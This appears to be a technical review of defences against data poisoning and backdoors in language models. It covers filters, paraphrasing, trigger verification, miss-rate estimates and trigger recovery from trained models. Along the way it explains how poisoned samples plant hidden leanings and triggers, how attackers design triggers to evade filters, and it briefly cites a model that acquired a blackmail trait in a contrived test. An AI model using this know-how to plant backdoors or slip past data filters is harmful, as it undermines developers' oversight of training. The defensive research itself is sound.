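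| Word-ratio filter, basic | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% | 63% |
| Word-ratio filter, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% | 61% |
| Judge, basic | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% | 54% |
| Judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% | 33% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% | 63% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% | 58% |
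| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% | 57% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% | 32% |

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest looked for unusual samples or groups in text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning. The classifier was given labelled samples of the same four kinds of poison, but it sorted samples correctly into five categories, the four kinds and clean data, only about 30% of the time. Guessing would give 20%.

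Draganov and colleagues call the effect of the strongest defences marginal. That seems too harsh on paraphrasing, which lowered the average from 60% to 33% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 57% to 39% for the larger GPT-4.1. With about 50 questions per test, two models can easily differ by ten points by chance. Chance might explain the rise from 36% to 52% for the UK, but not the fall from 78% to 24% for Reagan. Still, a developer who paraphrased all the data would usually get a model that had clearly learned the leaning.

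One explanation is that models learn in pretraining to associate subtle patterns of wording and framing with particular subjects. For example, in the UK samples that the informed judge removed, a reply to someone whose pet had died began "Oh, love, how dreadful", and a list of party supplies included "bin liners", which the paraphraser changed to "trash bags". But removing the samples with visible British usage did not remove the leaning, and Draganov and colleagues do not know which features of the text cause it.

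### Limits of the Phantom Transfer tests

Poisoning the whole dataset made several of the defences almost certain to fail. The embedding filters look for samples that differ from the majority, and these datasets had no clean majority. Their failure here is weak evidence of how they would perform on a file in which 1% of the samples are poisoned.

Deleting samples also cannot lower the poisoning rate of a dataset that is entirely poisoned, since even a filter that caught 90% of the samples would leave only poisoned ones. This matters because the strength of the leaning depended on the share of poisoned samples, not their number. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples produced about as strong a leaning as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones.

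By contrast, the number of poisoned samples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. The two findings are probably compatible. Clean samples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor. A leaning without a trigger affects the model's answers generally, so every clean answer in the training data pulls the model back towards neutrality. An outsider who can add only a few hundred samples to a large dataset would therefore struggle to plant such a leaning.

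The type of request also mattered. After training on 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended requests, such as "tell me a story", the model named the subject more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time after training on 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended requests. A factual question leaves little room for a leaning to affect the answer.

The test was also difficult for the informed judge because the researchers had already used a similar judge to remove any response with a detectable liking for the subject. A real attacker could do this too, but a different or more capable judge might find more. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test human readers.

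All the poisoned responses were short. The researchers trained the models to be concise as well as to hold the preference, and they did not test reinforcement learning or tasks such as writing good code.

### The version with a trigger

Draganov and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a similar way, aiming for a model that would favour Catholicism only when the user mentioned Reagan. In half of a 50,000-sample dataset, the prompts leaned towards Reagan and the responses leaned towards Catholicism, while the other half was clean.

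They trained the same four models as in the main experiments and asked them about religion with no added context, with an unrelated context such as jazz, with the United States as context, and with Reagan as context. The models mentioned Catholicism more often when the context was the United States, and more often still when it was Reagan. The models had therefore learned an imprecise condition. Neither filtering with the informed judge nor paraphrasing the data reliably prevented this.

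The paraphrasing result is less surprising if the paraphraser rewrote only the responses, as it did in the main experiments, because the prompts would then have kept whatever the models used as a trigger. Rewriting the prompts too would be a fairer test.

The attack was also unreliable, working much less well when the researchers reversed the subjects so that Catholicism was meant to trigger a liking for Reagan. It used 25,000 poisoned samples, half of the data, which is far more than most outsiders could add. This version of the attack shows that a trigger need not appear as a phrase anywhere in the training data, but it doesn't show that an attacker could plant one with a few hundred samples.

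### Grounding the rewrite in benign examples

A paraphraser told only to reword a text has no reason to remove anything harmful from it. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, propose giving the rewriter examples of harmless text to imitate. For each training sample, the program does the following:

1. Convert the sample to an embedding.
2. Find the three most similar samples in a trusted dataset.
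3. Give the rewriter those three examples, the suspect sample, and an instruction to rephrase the sample without any malicious content.
4. Train on the result instead of the original.

They offer a proof that the examples help. It assumes that the rewriter is in one of two hidden states, benign (B) or malicious (M), and that its state determines what it tends to write. If s is the instruction, x the suspect sample and b the set of trusted examples, Bayes' theorem gives

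$$\frac{P(B \mid s,b,x)}{P(M \mid s,b,x)} = \frac{P(b \mid B)}{P(b \mid M)} \cdot \frac{P(B \mid s,x)}{P(M \mid s,x)}$$

Harmless examples are more likely in a benign state than in a malicious one, so the first fraction on the right is greater than 1. Adding the examples therefore raises the odds of a benign rewrite.

The proof is weaker evidence than the experiments. It leaves x out of the first fraction, which assumes that the examples are independent of the sample once the state is known, but the program chooses them because they resemble the sample. The proof also doesn't show how much the odds improve.

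Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on sets of 800 samples. Half of the samples were poisoned to make the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The triggers were "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024", used separately or in combination. The table gives the share of triggered requests that the models did not refuse, averaged over five attacks:

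| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% |
| Rewriting with a safety instruction only | 40.2% |
| Rewriting with a safety instruction and examples | 30.7% |

The results varied by model. With examples, the rate fell from 68.7% to 16.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but only from 84.2% to 44.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

It is unclear why plain paraphrasing left the attacks so strong, since all the triggers were fixed phrases. A paraphraser may treat "Current year: 2024" as information and keep it. Enough poisoned samples may also have survived. If the rewriter left the trigger and harmful content intact in just 10% of them, 40 would remain, and a few dozen can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model of this size.

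Some of the remaining success may not depend on the trigger, because training on harmful answers can weaken a model's refusals in general. The results do not include a success rate for harmful requests without the trigger, which would separate this effect from the backdoor.

A second experiment used no trigger. Of 5,000 samples, 100 contained openly harmful material, and the researchers measured how often the trained models complied with a standard set of harmful prompts. Averaged over the four models, the compliance rate rose from 13% before training to 69% after. Plain paraphrasing reduced it only to 62%, while rewriting with examples reduced it to 31%. This supports the idea that a paraphrase keeps harmful content along with the rest of the meaning, and that a rewriter needs guidance to leave that content out.

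Rewriting 800 short samples with examples took 1.13 minutes on a single graphics processor. At that speed, 50,000 samples would take about 71 minutes, and a billion documents would take about 2.7 years even if they were all this short. Applying the method to a clean instruction dataset did not lower the models' average scores on seven general benchmarks. That dataset contained ordinary requests and answers, so the result is little evidence of how the method affects code or specialist text.

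### Replacing the response

Even a grounded rewrite starts from text that the attacker may have written. A developer who trusts the prompts more than the responses can discard the responses and have a trusted model write new ones.

Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, give a reason to consider rewriting responses instead of dropping samples. They studied unwanted traits that a version of Google's Gemini had acquired in fine-tuning, largely from the model that wrote its training responses. For two of these traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, they found small sets of prompts where having a different model write the responses removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not.

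Nobody had planted these traits, so this is only indirect evidence about an attack. But replacing the responses might also help against a backdoor. If a prompt still contained the trigger but a trusted model had written the response, the new model would learn from the sample to ignore the trigger. However, it would learn only from the trusted model's answers and lose anything the original responses did better.

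### Finding the leaning in the whole dataset

A signal too weak to see in one sample can be clear in an average. Suppose poisoning shifts some measurement of each response by 0.05 standard deviations. No filter could use so small a shift to identify individual poisoned samples. But the average of 50,000 samples has a standard error of 1/√50,000, or about 0.0045 standard deviations, so the average for a wholly poisoned dataset would differ from that of a clean one by about 11 standard errors.

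Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (26 November 2026), looked for such a signal in gradients, testing on the clean and poisoned datasets from *Phantom Transfer*. Their method, GradDiff, identified the planted trait by comparing gradients, without any description of what to look for. They are more broadly interested in cases with no attacker, where a model trained on another model's responses inherits that model's faults even after developers remove the responses that obviously show them.

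Text alone also contains a signal. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, average the embeddings of all the responses in a dataset and subtract the average for clean responses to the same prompts:

$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,a)\in D}\big(\phi(a) - \phi(a_{\text{clean}}(q))\big)$$

Here q is a prompt, a is its response in the dataset, a_clean(q) is a clean model's response, and φ converts text to an embedding. The method then finds the 20 closest terms in a large vocabulary. For one UK dataset, the closest words under simpler word-based embeddings included "telly", "bloke" and "Brits".

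When the clean responses came from an unbiased version of the model that wrote the poison, the 20 terms included one related to the true subject for 97% of the datasets and one related to a given wrong subject 7% of the time. A developer would rarely know which model the attacker used. With clean responses from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) compares fine-tuned models instead. It trains copies of one base model on several datasets from the same source and averages their parameter changes to estimate what the datasets have in common. Exaggerating that common change makes a hidden trait easier to recognise, and reversing it is meant to remove the trait. The method requires several datasets from one source, which a developer may not have.

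These methods would work poorly if only a small share of the data were poisoned. In the example above, a poisoning rate of 1% would reduce the average shift from 11 standard errors to 0.1. Jürß and Liò tested only wholly poisoned datasets with one subject each, and their measure does not distinguish liking from dislike. Diluting the poison would usually weaken the leaning too, but Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding clean data strengthened a planted behaviour.

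### Where the findings conflict

The two studies found similar effects from paraphrasing, which weakened the attack but left it working. It cut the average success rate by 45% in Halloran and Bhatt's tests, and by 46% for GPT-4.1 Mini in *Phantom Transfer*. Their conclusions differ more than these results do, because Halloran and Bhatt present rewriting as an effective defence, while Draganov and colleagues present paraphrasing as a failed one.

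Grounded rewriting has not been tested against Phantom Transfer. The rewriter removes harmful content, but the Phantom Transfer responses contain none. The proof that examples make a rewrite more likely to be benign doesn't help when every sample already looks benign. Imitating trusted examples might still dilute the subtle wording that carries the leaning, which would be easy to test.

Studies disagree about whether the data reveals the poison. Draganov and colleagues write that the poison cannot be filtered out even by someone who knows exactly how it got there. Their evidence supports this for the filters they tried, which all judged or rewrote samples one at a time. *GhostBusters* and the embedding study show that the dataset as a whole can reveal what the leaning is about. A developer who learns this does not know which samples to delete, but can reject the whole file or replace its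 responses.

A language model is not a substitute for counting repeated phrases. The triggers in *Be Kind, Rewrite* were fixed phrases in datasets where half of the samples were poisoned, so a phrase count would have found them easily. Rewriting the samples still left the attacks working 31% of the time. Paraphrasing also varies the wording of repeated phrases, which makes them harder to count. A developer who plans to rewrite the data should therefore count phrases in the original text first and keep a copy of it.

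## Confirming a suspected trigger and deciding what to delete

Counts, z-scores, perplexity and model-based filters all produce lists of suspected phrases, most of which are not triggers. A developer can test a phrase by training a model on the suspect data, then adding the phrase to samples that lack it and checking whether the model's answers change. A planted trigger should push nearly all the answers the same way, while a word like "the" should change hardly any.

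### Inserting the candidate into other samples

This test is the second half of Bad Memorization Cleanser, the defence by Wang and colleagues that first lists every element above a frequency cut-off. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. For each candidate, set aside the samples that contain it.
3. Add the candidate to the remaining samples and let the model label them.
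4. Find the label that the model gives most often. If at least 85% of the samples get it, treat the candidate as a trigger and delete the samples from step 2.
5. After testing every candidate, train a new model on the remaining data.

The program inserts suspected trigger words and sentences at random positions. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a backdoor planted with the trigger at one end of the text also responded to it at the other, so the exact position should rarely matter. If the suspected trigger is a sentence structure or style, a paraphrasing program rewrites each sample to match it.

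The 85% rule has a weakness in unbalanced datasets. Wang and colleagues do not say whether samples already in the target class count towards the 85%. Their results suggest that these samples do count, because the Bible-like style passed the test on the HSOL tweet dataset although the backdoor worked on only 72% of test inputs. If half the samples already have the target label, the rule requires changing only 70% of the others. If 90% already have it, every harmless word would pass. A developer can avoid this by counting only samples that the model labelled differently before the insertion.

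A high cut-off also misses weak backdoors, which may still be useful to an attacker. Moving the cut-off between 80% and 90% made almost no difference in the experiments, but the planted word in them worked 100% of the time. A more sensitive test would compare each candidate with random rare words. If the random words change 2% of the labels and the candidate changes 30%, the candidate is worth investigating.

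The developer can insert each candidate into 200 samples instead of all of them, which gives a rate near 85% a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Testing the 368 candidates found in SST-2 at the default cut-off would then take 73,600 predictions. The developer should test long repeated passages whole, because a fragment of a ten-word trigger may have no effect. For the same reason, the test will miss a trigger made of two separate words unless the developer inserts both together.

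### Training the test model on the right data

The test can find a backdoor only if the model has learned it. Suppose a developer saves time by training on a random tenth of the film reviews. Only about 10 of the 100 "plimvar" reviews would remain, probably too few to plant the backdoor, so the word would look harmless. A better subset would include every review containing one of the rarer candidates, plus a random selection of the rest.

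Training on the suspicious samples alone can also hide a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a planted behaviour, both in language models and in a small image classifier. They trained the classifier on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them "7". After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%.

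Bad Memorization Cleanser trains on the full dataset, so it avoids the mistake of testing suspected triggers in isolation. Its 85% cut-off could still miss a backdoor that works 60.5% of the time.

### Results of Bad Memorization Cleanser

Wang and colleagues tested the whole defence on three datasets with four kinds of trigger: a rare word, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and a style. These are the averages over the twelve experiments with BERT:

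| Filter | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 92.7% |
| CUBE | 20.8% | 92.1% |
| Bad Memorization Cleanser | 11.2% | 91.9% |
| All poison removed | 10.0% | 92.6% |

The last row shows how often a model without a backdoor gives the target label by mistake, so the defence came close to the best possible result. Its lead over CUBE, the clustering filter, comes mostly from one experiment in which CUBE failed completely. Without that experiment, the averages are 10.5% for the defence and 13.6% for CUBE.

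The difference was much larger when the attacker added the trigger only to reviews that already had the target label. CUBE left the attack success rate at 95.5%, while Bad Memorization Cleanser reduced it to 10.8%. Inserting a candidate trigger shows its effect on the model whether or not the poisoned samples were labeled correctly.

The defence took 474 seconds in the timing test, compared with 127 seconds for ordinary fine-tuning. Training twice took about 253 seconds of that, and searching for and testing candidates took the other 220 or so. CUBE took 434 seconds. These running times are practical for a small classifier, but few developers would pay to pretrain a large language model twice.

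The only test on a generative model was the Joe Biden attack, which the filter stopped completely. It is unclear how the name passed verification. The backdoor had worked only 44.5% of the time, below the 85% cut-off, and free text has no fixed set of labels to try. Wang and colleagues do not explain what they measured instead. Deleting the right samples stopped this attack, but the result is weak evidence that the verification step works on free text.

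### Natural triggers

The test measures a phrase's effect on a model, and some phrases have a strong effect even though nobody planted them. When Wang and colleagues hid the string "tq" in the HSOL dataset, their defence flagged it along with three slurs. The slurs appear so often in tweets labelled "offensive" that adding one to a harmless tweet changed how the model labelled it. Over ten runs, the defence found "tq" every time, but only 26.3% of the words it flagged were planted. In the other eleven combinations of dataset and trigger, every flagged element was planted.

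Such a phrase is a natural trigger, a name taken from research on "natural backdoors". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) finds these backdoors in models trained only on clean data, including a publicly available language model, and argues that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts.

Deleting natural triggers can damage a classifier. After Wang and colleagues removed the slurs, accuracy on HSOL fell from 95.6% to 90.2%, so the classifier made more than twice as many mistakes. This contradicts their claim that the removal had no significant effect on accuracy. Removing only the poison would have left accuracy at 94.1%. An offensive-language classifier needs examples of offensive language, and the filter had deleted many of them.

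A second model trained on older, trusted data can help to separate planted triggers from natural ones. Adding a slur to a tweet should still make this model more likely to label it "offensive", while adding "tq" should have no effect. The developer can also check where the samples came from, since a planted word may come from a few new accounts or a single supplier, whereas thousands of people use the same slurs. Neither check is conclusive, because new slang is also missing from old data and an attacker can use many accounts.

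A natural trigger may still need fixing. A classifier that labels a tweet offensive because of a slur alone will also flag tweets that quote abuse to report it. The remedy is to add inoffensive tweets that contain the slur, which weakens its connection with the label while keeping the offensive examples.

Poisoned models can also react to phrases that the attacker did not plant. *Patronus* (2025), a method for finding backdoors in pretrained language models, raised no false alarms on 15 clean models. In backdoored models, however, its search found these "unintended triggers" as well as the planted ones. Deleting the samples that contain an unintended trigger may leave the real poison in place, so the developer should retrain and test again before treating the problem as fixed.

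### Deleting the sample or only the phrase

Once a developer confirms that a phrase is a trigger, deleting every sample that contains it is usually the safest choice. For "plimvar", this removes 100 of the 50,000 reviews. The decision is harder when the trigger also appears in clean reviews. If 300 clean reviews contain it, deleting all 400 removes less than 1% of the dataset, but if 5,000 do, the developer would lose about a tenth of the dataset.

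Deleting only the trigger phrase keeps the rest of each sample, including whatever the attacker wanted the model to learn. In the film reviews, this would leave up to 100 hostile reviews labelled "positive", which would do little harm among 25,000 positive ones. The harm could be much greater in fine-tuning data for an agent. If the developer deletes the trigger from the request but leaves a malicious command in the response, the model may learn to issue that command on ordinary requests, without any trigger.

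Cutting out the poisoned text works better when it is a separable part of a valuable document. If an attacker posted a comment under a genuine news article, the developer can delete the whole comment and keep the article. When the trigger is a common phrase, the developer can delete only the samples in which it occurs with the target behaviour. This keeps the innocent samples, which pair the phrase with other outputs and so also teach the model to ignore it.

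Deleting only poisoned samples can still reduce a model's performance on its normal task. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, tested a filter for image-text pairs and used their knowledge of the poison to check the effect of each deletion. In one attack, removing only the detected poison cut the attack success rate from 97.2% to 0.2%, but performance on the normal task also fell, from 90.2% to 69.7%. The model had evidently learned something useful from the poisoned samples too. Replacing deleted samples with trusted ones of the same kind might avoid this loss.

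### What human review can add

People are good at judging a short list of phrases. Reading 368 candidates at 30 seconds each takes about three hours, and a reader would recognise the slurs in HSOL immediately. Reading samples one by one is less reliable. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) showed with images that an attacker can plant a backdoor using samples whose labels look correct, and warned that they would pass human inspection.

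A reviewer is more likely to recognize a trigger by comparing several samples that contain the same phrase. If 100 of a phrase's 400 uses are poisoned, a random selection of 20 will include at least one poisoned sample 99.7% of the time. If 100 of 5,100 are poisoned, a random selection of 20 will include none about two thirds of the time. For common phrases, the reviewer should therefore start with the samples that have the suspicious output.

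Review should also come before any accusation. On unpoisoned data, the filter by Li and colleagues removed 5% to 10% of each single-source collection and 20% of a mixed one. They warn against treating a deletion as proof that the contributor meant harm. A confirmed trigger that occurs only in one supplier's file is much stronger grounds for rejecting the file than a deletion by the filter.

### Retraining after the deletion

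Deleting samples does not change a model that has already learned from them. The reliable remedy is to retrain from a checkpoint that never saw the poison. In Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiments, models given the same training without poison did not issue the attacker's command in any backdoor test. Filtering fine-tuning data may not help if the pretrained model already has a backdoor, as He and colleagues note.

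If retraining is too expensive, the developer can continue training on clean data, but the results are hard to predict. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining weakened their backdoor only somewhat, and Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor survived all of clean post-training. But *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a case in which clean preference data switched a backdoor off. The attacker had poisoned 2% of 4,500 refusal examples, or about 90, and the backdoor's success rate was above 90% before the preference training.

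A developer who knows the trigger can also train the model to ignore it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) inserts the trigger 25 to 50 words into ordinary web text and trains the model on the original continuation. This takes far less compute than pretraining again, but it requires a confirmed trigger or one that responds to the same training.

### Why a high removal rate can fail

A filter that catches more than 90% of the poison can leave the backdoor fully working, because success depends mainly on how many poisoned samples remain. He and colleagues give the figures needed to estimate this. AG News had 108,000 training articles, of which 20%, or 21,600, were poisoned. Their combined filter missed 7.2% of these:

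$$108{,}000 \times 0.20 \times 0.072 \approx 1{,}555$$

The attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. (The number of articles they list after filtering fits a starting total of about 120,000 better, which would put the remainder nearer 1,730.) The same calculation for other filters and datasets gives:

| Dataset and trigger | Filter | Miss rate | Poisoned samples left | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
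| AG News, grammatical pattern | Combined z-score | 7.2% | 1,555 | 99.5% |
| SST-2, rare words | Activation clustering | 7.7% | 1,037 | 100% |
| QNLI, grammatical pattern | Activation clustering | 2.6% | 520 | 35.3% |
| SST-2, fixed sentence | Activation clustering | 2.5% | 337 | 100% |
| AG News, grammatical pattern | DAN | 1.1% | 238 | 5.8% |
| SST-2, fixed sentence | DAN | 0.1% | 13 | 3.8% |

All the rows except the first are rougher estimates, because He and colleagues made the rival filters delete as many samples as their own filter did before training the models, and the miss rates may not reflect that change. When the trigger was a fixed sentence in SST-2, clustering caught 97.5% of 13,470 poisoned reviews, but the roughly 337 that remained were enough for the attack to succeed every time. On QNLI, about 520 remaining samples produced a much weaker backdoor, so the number of poisoned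 samples an attack needs depends on the trigger and the task.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of missed samples more directly. Their filter caught 91% of the poisoned samples in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP. Deleting only those samples reduced the attack success rate from 81.2% to 79.0%, while deleting all the poisoned samples reduced it to 1.6%. In another attack, TokenSwap, the filter caught 92%, and deleting those samples reduced the rate from 76.8% to 6.5%. Similar removal rates can therefore have very different effects on attack success. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

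A filter that scores samples separately tends to miss some poisoned samples from every attack. Confirming a trigger phrase and deleting every sample that contains it avoids most of this problem. The search can still miss spelling variants of the phrase, and it doesn't help against triggers the developer never identified.

### Searching a billion documents for 250

Pretraining makes the trade between missed poison and lost clean data much harsher. Suppose a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, the number that planted a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. A filter has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which is lower than most of the filters tested on text have achieved:

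| | Documents | Deleted | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| Clean | 999,999,750 | about 1,000,000 | about 999,000,000 |

The filter deletes about 4,400 clean documents for each poisoned one. With N documents, P of them poisoned, a miss rate m and a false alarm rate f, the poisoned share of the deletions is

$$\frac{(1-m)P}{(1-m)P + f(N-P)} = \frac{225}{1{,}000{,}225} \approx 0.02\%$$

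The filter deletes too many documents for people to review them all and restore the clean ones. At one minute each, reading them would take 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. A random sample of 100 would most likely contain no poisoned documents.

Deleting a million documents may still be worthwhile. That is only 0.1% of the corpus, a tenth of the share that the last deduplication stage of *Olmo 3* removed. It reduces the number of poisoned documents to 25, well below the 100 that failed to plant the backdoor. An attacker would have to place about 2,500 poisoned documents in the corpus to get 250 past the filter.

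That calculation depends on the miss rate, which is hard to know for an attack nobody has seen. If the trigger is a fluent phrase and the filter flags odd text, it might miss 95% of the poison and leave about 237 documents. The developer would still lose the same million clean documents and get almost no protection.

The harm from false alarms also depends on which documents the filter deletes. If the false alarms fall evenly across a corpus of a billion documents, losing 0.1% will hardly affect the model. But if a quarter of those million deleted documents are in a language with only 2 million, that language loses 12.5% of its documents. A developer should therefore check the losses by language, subject and source before accepting the overall false-alarm rate.

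Aggressive filtering makes most sense when the model will run commands or handle credentials and the developer can replace the deleted text. It makes less sense for a scarce collection of medical records, where people can check the flagged records by hand instead. For fine-tuning data, both the losses and the manual checking are usually manageable. A 1% false alarm rate on the 50,000 film reviews would flag about 500 clean ones, which one person could read in a day or two.

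A developer can often avoid the full loss by using the filter only to find candidate phrases. If the 250 poisoned documents share a phrase, the filter will have flagged 225 of them, compared with an average of 0.25 for a phrase that occurs in 250 ordinary documents. Some drug names and foreign words will also be flagged at high rates, so the developer still has to confirm the phrase by inserting it or reading examples. Deleting every document with the confirmed phrase would then remove all 250 poisoned documents, including the 25 the filter missed, and the developer could restore nearly all of the million clean ones.

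## Testing a filter, and searching the data again after training

When a filter finds no triggers, either the data is clean or the filter missed them. A developer can estimate how often it misses triggers by planting harmless ones in a copy of the data and counting how many it fails to detect.

### Planting test triggers

Real poisoned datasets are too rare to test a filter on, so the developer has to make test cases. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists only a few documented poisoning attacks, on systems such as a chatbot and a spam filter that kept learning from new submissions.

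Each test trigger needs several samples and a harmless target behaviour. In fine-tuning data, the trigger could be a phrase that always comes before the same sentence about the weather. The samples must go in before the first step of the pipeline, because normalisation or deduplication could change them. The developer should keep a list of the samples so that none end up in the real training data.

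NIST describes how privacy researchers similarly plant "canaries", artificial and easily recognised examples, to measure how much of its training data a model memorises. Easily recognised examples would make a filter look better than it is, so a filter test should include triggers that read normally, and some that are not a fixed phrase, such as a sentence structure. The number of copies should range from below the filter's cut-off to well above it.

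Suppose a developer tests a filter that counts phrases and calculates z-scores on the 50,000 film reviews. The developer plants 20 different triggers for each combination of class and count, a few at a time. These invented results show how many of each 20 the filter missed:

| Trigger class | 10 copies | 30 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Fluent sentence | 20 | 2 | 0 |
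| Ordinary word with 300 innocent uses | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| Sentence structure | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The filter missed 152 of the 240 triggers, or 63%. That average means little, because it depends on which triggers the developer chose. The same filter would have missed none in a test with only nonsense words and fluent sentences, each in 100 reviews.

Testing on a small sample of the corpus can also make a filter look more effective than it is. If a phrase normally occurs in a million documents of a billion-document corpus, 250 extra copies are too few to distinguish from chance variation. In a random sample of a million documents, the phrase would occur about 1,000 times, give or take 32, so 250 planted copies would stand out. The filter would pass the test but miss the same trigger in the full corpus.

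### How much a perfect score proves

If a filter's true miss rate is m, its chance of catching all n planted samples is (1 − m)ⁿ, provided that each catch is independent of the others. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no misses in 300 samples, the upper limit m is 0.99%, so the miss rate is probably below about 1%. The limit rises to about 1.6% with one miss and about 2.6% with three.

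Samples that share a trigger are not independent, however. A phrase counter that finds "plimvar" finds it in all 100 reviews, and one that overlooks it overlooks all 100. For such a filter, n should be the number of different triggers. The table shows how little 300 planted samples can prove when they share triggers and the filter catches everything:

| Different triggers | Copies of each | Upper limit on the share of triggers missed |
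|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 63% |
| 30 | 10 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.0% |

The last row would not work for a phrase counter, because a phrase with one copy doesn't repeat. To lower the limit to 1% for triggers with 100 copies each, the developer would need to plant 299 different triggers, or 29,900 samples. Adding these to 50,000 reviews at once would change the dataset too much, so the developer would have to run the test in batches. The zeros in the film review test, with 20 triggers each, are compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%.

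These limits apply only to triggers of the kind planted. A filter could catch 300 nonsense words and still miss every trigger that is a fluent sentence. NIST cites a theoretical result that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. No test can therefore give one miss rate that holds for all attacks.

### Testing against someone who knows the filter

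A real attacker may know how the filter works and choose a trigger that evades it. To test for this, the developer can give the filter's code, cut-offs and reference corpus to a separate team and ask it to choose triggers that should get through. The team should face the same limits as an outside attacker, who can add a limited number of samples but cannot control the training. The developer should report the team's results in a separate row, because averaging them with the ordinary tests would hide them.

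Filters that do well against standard attacks often do badly when tested against attacks designed to evade them. NIST gives an example from federated learning, in which many parties send updates to a shared model. Defences try to discard malicious updates, but attackers got past them by designing the updates with the defence in mind.

Evading a filter can also weaken the attack. Hughes and colleagues gave extra training to some of the models in *ToxScreen*, their collection for testing detectors. The training was meant to keep each model's internal activations on ordinary inputs close to those of the original model, so that a detector would have less to find. Backdoors meant to stop refusals then succeeded only about 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% without the extra training. Backdoors meant to make answers negative still succeeded about 68% of the time, excluding one model that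 the training had ruined. An outsider who only supplies data could not add this training, but the results show why a test has to measure attack success as well as evasion.

### Training on what the filter leaves

To measure attack success, the developer trains a model on the filtered data and tries each test trigger on new inputs. Tests on ordinary inputs cannot replace this step. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for software developers, gives the same warning in its guide *Development-time threats*.

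Testing the filter requires comparing the backdoor's success rate after filtering with the rates for two other models. The first is trained on the data before filtering and shows whether the planted backdoor works at all. If it doesn't, a success rate of zero after filtering isn't evidence that the filter worked. The second is trained without any planted samples and gives the baseline success rate.

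If the attack failed on all 300 triggered inputs, the developer could estimate that model's attack success rate at below about 1%. Another training run could still give a very different result, as it did for Hu and colleagues, so the developer should repeat the training with several random seeds.

A developer training a large model will probably have to test the filter on a smaller one. The smaller model is a reasonable substitute for simple backdoors, because the number of poisoned samples they need hardly changes with model size. Training the model to produce a fixed sentence about the weather is also a fairly strict test, because more complicated behaviours seem to need more samples. If the filter leaves too few samples to teach that sentence, it has probably left too few to teach an agent to leak credentials.

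### Recovering a trigger from the trained model

Training gives the developer another way to search the data, because a model that has learned a backdoor holds information about its trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, February 2026) describes how to extract that information. The method requires the model's files, but no training data or prior knowledge of the trigger.

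The method relies on three properties of the backdoored models they studied:

- They reproduce poisoned samples. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, it often wrote out a training example. In the models with a fixed target sentence, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model family.
- They process the trigger in a recognisable way. Attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each token influences the others, links the trigger's tokens to each other but only weakly to the rest of the prompt. The model's next words also become much more predictable.
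- They respond to parts of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually needed at least three of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers.

The scanner has four steps. It first collects 510 outputs from the model, varying the settings for how the model chooses each word. It then groups similar outputs and finds the character sequences that recur in at least a third of the outputs in the largest group. It joins these sequences into longer strings. This greatly shortens the search, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

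Next, the scanner cuts the strings into candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

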